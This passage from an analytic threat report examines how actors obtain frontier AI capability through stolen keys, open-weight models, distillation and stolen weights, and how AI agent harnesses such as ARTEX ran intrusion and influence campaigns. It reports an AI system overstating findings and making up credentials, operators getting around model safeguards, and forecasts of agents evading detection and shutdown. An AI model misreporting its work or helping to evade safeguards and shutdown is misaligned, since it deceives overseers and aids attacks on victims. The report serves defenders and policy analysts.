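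Customers' keys give access only to what the developer sells to customers, as the Russian-speaking criminal group GTG-50020 discovered. The group used to break into hotel-booking and financial companies, and in one case it sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. It then turned to the AI industry, where it stole an AI vendor's keys to several developers' models and used them for further attacks. It attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in about four days, repeating one method with small changes. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and that all of them failed. This is encouraging as regards criminals, but it is weak evidence about a state, which could spend years on the problem and bribe staff.

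### Open-weight models on owned or hijacked machines

An open-weight model is free to download, so the actor pays only to run it. For a short campaign, the actor could rent the servers priced above for a few weeks.

Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes what such models can already do. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used the freely available harness Cairn to run 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access to or took data from ten of them. They used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, for 13 operations, V4 Flash for eight and V4 Pro for four. None of the models refused. The attackers may have rented the models online, but anyone who wanted privacy could have done the same work on their own machines. The attackers switched to V4 Pro when they retried targets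 that V4 Flash had failed to breach, so they evidently thought a better model was worth paying for.

An actor can avoid even the cost of hardware by using someone else's. From September 2023 to November 2025, the China-linked espionage group UNC6508 stole data from American and Canadian medical, military and academic research institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group also installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. If so, the victims supplied the computing power, and no AI company received requests it could inspect.

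If the actor runs the model on a hijacked machine, the machine's owner and the cloud provider can notice the operation, but not if the actor owns the hardware. Ticong points out that research institutions already use so much computing power that an extra model is easy to overlook. Better monitoring of cloud accounts would therefore make hijacking harder, but no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

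### How far behind open-weight models are

Well-resourced actors can always use open-weight models, so the best open-weight model sets the minimum capability available to them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of how far these models lag, measured as the time they take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

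AISI's comparison is more relevant to intrusion, though it is some months older. AISI gave open and closed models 70 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Overall, AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

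Other estimates of the gap range more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September estimate of three to six months from Mozilla, and an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The article also suggests that restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring all models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

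A gap in months becomes more useful to an analyst when converted into a gap in ability. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, a closed model could complete cyber tasks longer than an open one could by a factor of:

ratio = 2^(gap in months ÷ 4.7)

| Estimate | Gap | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 3–6 months | 1.6–2.4 |
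| AISI, 2026 | 4–7 months | 1.8–2.8 |
| Epoch AI, GLM 5.3 against Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months | 2.4–2.8 |
| Tom's Hardware, possible future gap | 9 months | 3.8 |

If a developer's identity checks kept out every malicious operator, those operators would download the best open-weight model and carry on with tasks roughly half as long. This would be a nuisance to a fraudster or to the people who broke into ten organisations with Cairn. The checks would matter much more to an operator whose plan needed an ability that only the newest closed models had, though the protection would last just until open-weight models caught up some months later.

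A control on closed models therefore denies the actor only the abilities that open-weight models lack, and only until they catch up. If the gap between closed and open-weight models fell to zero, even a perfect control would deny nothing to an actor able to run its own model. With a gap of nine months, defenders would have nine months to use the closed model to find and repair their own weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra had solved AISI's hardest simulated network by December 2026. If open-weight models follow by three to nine months, the owners of real networks have until between March and September 2027 to prepare for free models that can do the same. AISI cautions that its measured lag does not predict future ones, so these dates are only a planning assumption.

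### Distillation

An actor can close the gap through distillation, among other ways. It sends a closed model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed such campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers. It gives totals for five of the developers, over periods of different lengths.

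| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, more than | Average per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the campaigns ran for all 92 days. Alibaba's average is consistent with the peak Anthropic recorded, nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account sent a request about every 100 seconds, a rate that a busy programmer's agents might also reach.

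All the totals come from a company that competes with the accused, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports that China's government also rejected a similar April accusation from the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

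The cost of a campaign this large depends mostly on the length of the answers. At $30 per million output tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $4.5 million. Answers of 10,000 tokens, which are plausible for long reasoning, would cost $45 million. Training a student model the size of V4 Pro on the shorter set would take about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly $90,000 of chip time at the rates used earlier. Relays and stolen keys would lower the cost of the answers, and failed runs would raise the cost of training.

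Distillation usually leaves the student model between its old ability and the teacher's. Anthropic found in experiments that distilling from a frontier model can give the student dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about either subject. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer. The teacher's developer may notice the questions sent to its model, but it cannot see how anyone later uses the student.

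Few operators need to run a campaign themselves. Anthropic says Zhipu used Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models, so anyone who downloads a later GLM model may benefit without sending Claude a request.

To make distillation harder, Anthropic blocks requests that look like bulk harvesting and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Zhipu tried to harvest Fable's cyber abilities and gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If all the leading developers had equally strong defences, the gap between their models and the alternatives would probably widen, and every other control on their models would become more valuable.

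### Stolen weights

An actor that steals a model's weights gets the full model, possibly before its release. The stolen copy runs without the filters on the developer's servers, and further training can make it less likely to refuse requests. The developer will not see how the stolen copy is used and may not know about the theft.

Thieves already steal models from less well-defended companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that extortionists stole models, source code and research from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in the second quarter of 2026 and threatened to publish them. A drug company's specialised model is unlikely to help an actor break into a government ministry. UNC6508 is more worrying because it looks specifically for proprietary AI research, though the institutions it attacked were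 not frontier developers.

A stolen model also goes out of date. With a gap of 93 days, a thief who takes a newly released model has about three months before a free one is as good, and needs servers and engineers to use it. Unreleased models are more valuable to steal because they stay ahead for longer. The remedy is better security at the developer, which has to prevent the first theft because the developer cannot take the weights back.

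### Training from scratch

Training a model independently requires no one's permission, but it isn't worth the money for almost anyone. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 6.9 million H100 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or about a month on ten thousand chips. At $3 per chip-hour, this comes to $21 million, twice the budget of an OC4 operation. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments, and the leading models require considerably more computation.

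Even a successful training run would probably produce a model worse than those anyone can download for free. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have experienced staff and large budgets, and they still trail the best closed models by months. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Export controls on chips can slow an actor's attempt to train its own model, and a cloud company may notice a customer renting thousands of chips. The exceptions are states and companies that already control a leading developer.

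### Comparing the routes

Actors often combine routes. Google found a server whose attack software was connected to several closed models as well as some running locally, so losing one account would not have stopped it. An analyst should therefore ask what the actor would use after losing its main route. For most well-resourced actors, the fallback is an open-weight model on their own machines.

| Route | Cost | Model obtained | Who can see the use | What would close it |
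|---|---|---|---|---|
| False account | List price plus the disguise | Best public model, with safeguards | Developer | Identity checks; removing linked accounts together |
| Reseller relay | $0.10–$25 per million tokens from criminal relays | Uncertain, and perhaps not the one advertised | Relay; developer, without the customer's identity | Shutting all of the relay's accounts |
| Stolen keys | No token costs, only the theft or purchase of the key | Whatever the victim can use | Developer and victim, if they notice | Quick revocation, spending limits, alerts |
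| Open-weight model | About $210,000–$630,000 a year for DeepSeek's V4 models; no hardware cost if hijacked | About 3–7 months behind, with weak safeguards | Nobody on owned machines; the owner and cloud provider on hijacked ones | Nothing, once the weights are public; monitoring can stop hijacking |
| Distillation | Perhaps $4.5–$45 million at Alibaba's scale | Better than the original student, without the teacher's safeguards | Developer, during harvesting only | Equally strong defences at all leading developers |
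| Stolen weights | A major intrusion or a bribed insider, plus servers | The best, possibly unreleased | Nobody, after the theft | Security at the developer |
| Training from scratch | $21 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, before staff and data | Usually worse than a free download | Chip seller or cloud provider, during training | Limits on large purchases and rentals of chips |

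## What memory and repetition add

An actor with several routes to a model can lose one and continue its campaign as long as it keeps the files that the harness loads into each session. Such files have become common. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that operators, especially in influence operations, were relying less on individual prompts and more on persistent memory files.

Four of its cases show what an operator gains from memory and repetition. Anthropic uses GTG numbers to label groups that misuse AI. GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage group that attacked hotel wi-fi companies.

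| Group | Aim | What the system kept or repeated | Human role | Scale | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha | Espionage and the discovery of software flaws | Target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions | Built the workflows, read the output, joined in intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted; 13 scheduled collection agents | Data taken from an education company and a Southeast Asian government agency; access to a retailer's live systems |
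| GTG-84002, one person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide | A doctrine file, reused in hundreds of sessions | One person ran five lines of work | About 300 false accounts | Posts on several platforms; delivery of the other work unconfirmed |
| GTG-84006, linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Promoting the MEK and recruiting inside Iran | Long-term memory files on a shared agent platform | A committee approved content | More than 500 social media channels scraped | Live conversations under a real activist's name; wider engagement unconfirmed |
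| GTG-20006, Russian espionage group | Intelligence on Ukraine and its drone suppliers | A loop that rebuilt detected tools | Chose targets and refined the workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records |

### Resuming work and adding to it

GTG-10007 kept the fullest records of the four. Each session began with the accumulated target lists, credentials and instructions, so an operator could stop halfway through an intrusion and resume later. This suited a small team that included at least two undergraduates.

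The records also made later sessions more productive. In each round of reconnaissance, the agents saved their findings and used them to widen the next round's list of targets. Other agents searched network equipment for unknown flaws, checked their ideas against a knowledge base they had built up, and tested the promising ones on copies of the equipment in the group's laboratory. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, although the wider effort did yield working attacks on several families of equipment.

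The group's thirteen collection agents ran unsupervised on a schedule. They downloaded public material such as American military web pages and contract notices, and other software summarised it, scored it and sent digests to a portal. Anthropic reports no decision or operation that resulted from the digests. Since everything in them was public, the group probably gained broader coverage more than secrets.

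GTG-20006 relied on repetition more than on accumulated knowledge. Its agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's malware, rebuilt any program that had been caught, and repeated the process until the products no longer flagged it. A new detection used to slow an attacker down because someone had to rework the tool by hand. Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, rebuild a tool faster than defenders can develop and deploy the next detection.

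Neither Anthropic nor CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives the loop's duration or the number of rebuilds, so the case doesn't show how long such a system works unattended. The same group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files without human involvement, but it is also unclear how long those ran.

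### One aim over hundreds of sessions

GTG-84002's operator ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. A master file set out a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and the harness supplied it to Claude in session after session. The operator used this one file to manage false accounts, create a front organisation that copied a real Swiss one, and write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also used it to compile dossiers on journalists and members of the European Parliament, and on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

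An office doing the same work would have to brief its staff and make sure they followed the briefing, and some of them might object or talk to a reporter. The doctrine file replaced the briefing, so the operator did not have to explain the mission again each morning, though the model could still refuse.

GTG-84006's members used the same method as a group. They shared an agent platform where each workspace had its own memory files listing banned words, approved sources and rules for running accounts. One member loaded the MEK's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session, although a committee still approved material and managers reviewed corrections.

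Anthropic points out that the people producing content under this arrangement need not coordinate or even know one another. A state could give a finished workspace to contractors in several countries and tell each of them very little. Anyone who questioned one contractor would learn little about the others without also obtaining the files.

### Moving to another account or model

An operator in Bangladesh, whom Anthropic calls GTG-54006, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news supporting the Awami League, a party then out of power. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which works out to about 100 batches, or three to four per account if the operator used the accounts evenly. Losing an account would have disrupted the operation very little, because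 the instructions were in the program.

A platform that sold life-science researchers covert access to American models recovered almost as easily. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The software also sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them, so customers did not have to find another service.

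GTG-84002's persona and doctrine file were also on the operator's own platform. Anthropic's ban ended the operator's access to Claude but presumably left both intact. It is not publicly known whether the operator resumed with another model. Switching takes some work, since instructions tuned to one model may work poorly with another, but far less than starting the campaign from scratch.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was four months behind closed models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but seven months behind on longer exercises in simulated networks. An intruder who falls back on an open-weight model therefore loses more ability on the long jobs where persistent memory is most useful.

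A propagandist gives up much less. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher et al., 2026) describes experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers wrote short political posts in the voices of invented people. Nobody has yet tested this in a real coordinated campaign, but the Bangladeshi operator needed a model mostly to write such posts.

### What the records cost the operator

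False reports of success, like those from ARTEX's agents, do more damage in a system that stores records of its work, as ARTEX does, because every later session may treat a stored report as fact. In a system without memory, a false report disappears when the session ends.

Suppose that each session adds ten findings to the file and that 5% of them are false. After 100 sessions, the file contains about 50 false findings among 1,000. If a plan depends on ten of these findings, the chance that all ten are true is only 60% (0.95¹⁰). If the agents retest every finding and catch nine out of ten errors, the chance rises to about 95%. Retesting uses more tokens, and in an intrusion each probe gives the victim another chance to notice.

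Some operators evidently worried about bad notes, although Anthropic documents no campaign that failed because of them. GTG-10007 told its agents to require evidence for the flaws they recorded. GTG-50020, the criminal group that attacked AI companies, had its agents' findings retested before merging them into a report.

This problem is harder for influence operations, because the operator cannot simply retest whether a post persuaded anyone. An Istanbul technology firm sold a platform with about a thousand false accounts for manipulating Malaysian elections. Its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, which Anthropic could not verify. The false accounts generated views and likes, so a client who used the dashboard to adjust the campaign would mostly be learning from the platform's own activity.

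The records can also be evidence of who is behind an operation. GTG-84002's operator designed the campaign to be untraceable, yet the doctrine file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. Internal reports described the account network's apparent independence as its greatest strategic asset. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence. A more careful operator would have left out the names, but an agent has to be told whom it is writing for to write well for them. Fuller notes therefore improve the agent's work but reveal more if they leak.

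Keeping the notes on a private server helps the operator only a little if the developer hosts the model, because the harness has to send the relevant text to the developer with every request. If the operator also hosts the model, investigators have to find the notes on the operator's machines.

Repetition can expose an operation even when nobody finds its files. On 11 September 2025, a network of supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic now looks for the habits of operations it has already caught. This gives operators a reason to vary their routines, but doing so loses some of the savings from automation.

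### How far AI-run influence operations have reached

The operators had worked out how to produce content but not how to find an audience for it. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The LKM network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but drew little observable engagement. Anthropic placed it and GTG-84006 in Category Two, and placed GTG-84002 and the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because their material appeared on several platforms.

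The highest rating, Four, went to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic. Its operator used Claude to write material for a radio station. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic found that operations reached the widest genuine audiences when state media distributed their material. Claude made the material easier to write, but those outlets already had listeners and viewers.

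These ratings probably understate what such operations could achieve, because Anthropic sees the operations while they are producing content and disrupted several before they could build a following. The scale also measures only how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

The testimony written for the UN is the least certain of the claimed effects. Anthropic refers in its summary of trends to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Human Rights Council, but states in its detailed account of GTG-84002 that it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. The detailed account is more cautious and is the better one for analysts to use.

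### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) forecast malicious swarms more capable than any of these operations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied voices, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such a swarm could make an opinion look widely held. People judge what to believe partly from what their peers seem to believe, so thousands of apparently independent voices would distort that judgement.

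Schroeder and colleagues compare AI swarms with the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran false Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not attribute this entirely to technical shortcomings, but they expect AI to remove the limits of cost, pace and experimentation that human labour imposed. A swarm might run millions of small tests of its messages and spread the ones that worked.

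Persistent identities, shared instructions and work across platforms have all since appeared in real operations, but adaptation has appeared only in part. GTG-84006's agent studied about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then held live political conversations with his contacts, so it had to respond to what they wrote. But none of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report included a network of agents that measured public reaction and changed the campaign's strategy by itself. The Bangladeshi pipeline needed little supervision and hardly adapted.

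Fraudsters have come closer to the necessary scale. The fake dating network that sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people, according to Anthropic. That is at most about 94 messages per person. The software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages, so this was not a full swarm either, but sustaining thousands of deceptive conversations at once is now technically possible. The dating network could also measure its success in payments, while a political campaign has no signal that clear.

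By October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, according to the follow-up by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues. The follow-up places AI-enabled operations on a ladder of four levels:

1. In AI-assisted content production, people use models to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas have distinct identities but remain largely under human direction.
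3. In adaptive multi-agent campaigns, agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Goal-revising swarms also change their intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks among themselves.

The radio operation fits the first level, and GTG-84002 and the LKM network fit the second. GTG-84006 also fits the second because people kept control of the content, but it has some features of the third, since its agent held conversations and worked without direction within each session. Nothing in Anthropic's report reaches the fourth level.

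Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed human and AI operations to remain the most immediate concern. People supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility, while models supply volume and translation. One reason is that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, which makes false personas in those languages easier to spot but also hampers automated moderation. A well-resourced actor can hire local speakers to make up for the models' weakness, but defenders may not be able to.

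### The forecast of autonomous hackers

In March 2026, researchers published a comparable forecast for intrusion. They described "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To qualify, an agent would have to be capable of operations at RAND's OC3 level or above. The researchers listed five core tactics that such an agent or its operator would need to use, and countermeasures to delay, defend against, detect and disrupt the agent.

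| Core tactic | Seen in Anthropic's cases | Not seen in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Establish and maintain infrastructure | GTG-20006's agents registered web domains and set up servers | Agents that set up and maintain the machines running their own model |
| Coordination, command and control | GTG-10007's lead agent divided work among subagents | Agents coordinating a whole campaign with nobody in charge |
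| Acquire compute and financial resources | GTG-50020's attacks switched automatically to a victim's AI keys | Agents that raise enough money to sustain themselves |
| Evade detection and shutdown | GTG-20006's agents rebuilt detected tools | An agent that survives a ban or seizure without human help |
| Adaptation and capability improvement | GTG-10007's agents built up a knowledge base | Agents that retrain their own model or redesign their own harness |

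Each tactic has therefore appeared in some form, but in different operations and with people doing part of the work. For instance, GTG-20006's operators edited their workflow instructions themselves. People also kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to choose and how to turn stolen data into money. Anthropic also reports that several of the most serious breaches it found came from operations in which a human directed every step, so autonomy is a poor measure of harm.

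The March forecast put the technical feasibility of a complete system between 2028 and 2030. The calculation assumes that the system must be able to complete tasks that take a human professional a month, or about 192 working hours, with a 50% chance of success:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(192 ÷ current time horizon in hours)

The first two rows below reproduce the forecast's estimates, based on METR's software tasks and AISI's cyber tasks. The other two use the same calculation with later figures.

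| Starting point | Time horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Month-long tasks reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 7 months | 4.9 | late 2028 |
| AISI, mid-2025 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 8 months | 7.2 | spring 2030 |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | about 16 hours | 7 months | 3.6 | mid-2028 |
| AISI, mid-2025, with its February 2026 rate | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4.7 months | 7.2 | spring 2028 |

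The later figures make the end of the range almost two years earlier. The last row combines a 4.7-month doubling time, which AISI calculated at 80% reliability, with a starting horizon at 50%. This mismatch may matter little, since AISI's previous estimate of the doubling time was eight months at both levels. Later models beat even the faster trend, so the projected date of spring 2028 could be too late.

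Other considerations point to a later date. The tests hardly measure whether an agent can stay hidden for months. If a campaign required completing six-month tasks, the system would need another 2.6 doublings, which would take 12 to 18 months at the rates in the last two rows. A complete system would also not be possible until the last of its abilities matured.

A well-resourced actor does not have to wait, because it can pay people to rent the servers, replace banned accounts and correct the notes, and leave the rest to existing agents. The March forecast acknowledges this option but notes that each human intervention gives investigators another chance to identify the operator. The 2028–2030 estimate is therefore more useful for judging when a small group could run a campaign of this kind than when a state could.

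## What the system can reach online: intrusion and surveillance

A command line with an internet connection is about the cheapest way for an operator to let an agent act on the world. It lets agents break into networks and watch people, the two kinds of misuse with the fullest public record. Both used to need a large staff. In a few cases, investigators saw the agents' instructions as well as the damage, and these cases give the best evidence of how much the agents did and what people still decided.

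### GTG-1002: thirty targets and a few successes

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was Chinese state-sponsored and targeted about 30 organisations that September, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An operator entered a target, and the harness split the work into small tasks, assigned them to subagents and kept the records. The group evaded Claude's safeguards long enough to launch the campaign, but its sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

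Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the agents moved from scouting a network to attacking it, before they used stolen credentials to go deeper, and before they took data out.

| Part of the intrusion | Agents' time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and sorting the contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

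If the operator's shorter times go with the agents' shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator put in 3–5% of the hours. Anthropic attributes a much larger share, 10–20% of total effort, to people, presumably because its figure includes setting up each campaign. Both percentages measure the amount of work. Anthropic inferred the agents' share from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so a thousand routine probes count for far more than one decision to steal from a ministry.

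Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and "critical" discoveries that were already public. Anthropic concludes that the operators had to check every result carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But 20 minutes is not long to check six hours of work, so either the operators checked less than they should have or Anthropic's timings exclude the checking.

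Readers have good reason to treat the 80–90% figure with caution. It comes from a company describing its own product, with no breakdown by victim or by stage. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders could have looked for in their own logs, so outside researchers had nothing to test the figure against. (Its September 2026 report does list such traces for several cases.) MITRE ATT&CK's entry for the campaign describes the group more cautiously, as having a likely link to China, but the entry follows Anthropic's account and does not independently confirm it. Anthropic could read the operators' requests, so its evidence is stronger on what they asked Claude to do than on what happened inside the victims' networks.

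GTG-1002 wrote little malware of its own. It used standard, freely available security tools and put its engineering effort into connecting them to the model. Others could copy that work, and within a year anyone could download something similar.

### ARTEX, a harness anyone can download

In July 2026, a user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership in November and began selling a professional version, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

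Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) summarises Microsoft's description of how ARTEX works. The operator defines which systems are in scope, and one model turns that scope into objectives whose completion the software can verify. Planner agents decide what to try, worker agents try it, and a reporter agent writes up the results for the operator. The agents record their findings in a shared graph of machines, accounts and weaknesses, so each worker can use what the others discover. ARTEX works with any model.

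ARTEX's first known victims were the South Korean financial institutions mentioned earlier, which lost the personal information of about 67,000 people. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports that Japanese investigators found ARTEX on six overseas servers aimed at about 80 businesses. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the European Commission had to take its staff payroll and medical-claims applications offline after an ARTEX attack. Two larger campaigns in October brought the tool to wide attention.

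### Vapor Panda's two totals

Vapor Panda, the Chinese-linked espionage group whose token costs we covered earlier, began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecoms companies and 19 organisations in the United States. The operator picked the targets, set the goals and stepped in at decision points. The agents followed several lines of attack at once and switched to another when one failed.

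The Vanguard USA (2026) makes clear that CrowdStrike's figures of about 140 victims and nine victims measure different things. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of the 200 targets, or about 140, either had a confirmed compromise or showed signs that it judged, with moderate confidence, to indicate a successful intrusion. This figure counts confirmed and probable break-ins, regardless of what the attackers did afterwards. The nine are the organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did once they were inside, such as installing a hidden way back in.

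The true number of seriously affected organisations probably lies between nine and 140. CrowdStrike presumably sees little inside networks that do not run its software, and on at least one occasion the operator told the agents to look for machines without it. The 140, however, includes any organisation an agent got into, even if it found nothing useful there. An analyst should use nine as the minimum for harm, and 140 as an estimate of how many organisations had a weakness the agents could exploit.

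### Storm-0940 and the 2,250 attempts

The other October campaign began when Storm-0940, a group Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, obtained stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup. This service has standing permission to enter its customers' Microsoft cloud accounts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of these accounts. Most of the targeting failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

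Some later accounts described the attempts as successes. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026), for example, reports that the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customers. The best public count of actual break-ins comes from the security firm Huntress. By 17 October, it had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, and the attackers had gained access to more than 300 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

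The widely repeated figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute is also misleading. It matches the peak rate of a separate burst of password guessing against 327 accounts at eight organisations, which failed more than 151,000 times and never succeeded. Successful sign-ins with the stolen credentials were slower, at more than 200 in just under four minutes, or about one a second.

It is not clear how much of this needed AI. Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers went through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a script working from a list. A competent programmer could have written one years ago. The stolen credentials gave the campaign its reach, and no one has publicly established how Storm-0940 got them. The agents probably contributed more after entry, when the attackers had to understand each customer's unfamiliar setup and extend their privileges in it.

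### The FBI alert and the breaches at American agencies

The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against government, finance, defence, healthcare and other sectors. According to IBTimes UK, the bureau believes the tool could let people with limited expertise run sophisticated operations against several organisations at once. By then, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, though the FBI thought the true number of installations was higher.

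Twelve days later Microsoft named six groups that had adopted ARTEX, four Chinese and two North Korean. One of them, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least eight American telecoms companies by December 2024, long before ARTEX existed. The group evidently did not need ARTEX to get into telephone networks, so it more likely adopted the tool to save labour.

On 24 November *The New York Times* reported a breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and other American intelligence agencies use to analyse public and commercial information. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the newspaper reported on 4 December that officials were quite confident that hackers affiliated with China had entered that system, and thought it likely that the attackers had used ARTEX on the FBI's National Crime Information Center. The *Times* also connected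 the tool to intrusions at the Department of Agriculture.

These claims come from officials speaking to a newspaper, and little published evidence supports them. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI alert does not connect ARTEX to any of these breaches, and that China denies responsibility. TechRadar describes attackers taking data from the intelligence system, but Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) found no confirmation that they did. Even if they took nothing, seeing a record of what analysts had searched for could show a rival which subjects interest the US government.

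The use of ARTEX adds almost nothing to the case that China was responsible, although early reports treated it as one sign. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate, and the company Infrawatch has counted more than 130 variants. Two North Korean groups use ARTEX, as do ordinary criminals. Analysts should still give the attribution to China some weight, because officials may have better evidence that they have not published.

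### An attack with nobody at the keyboard

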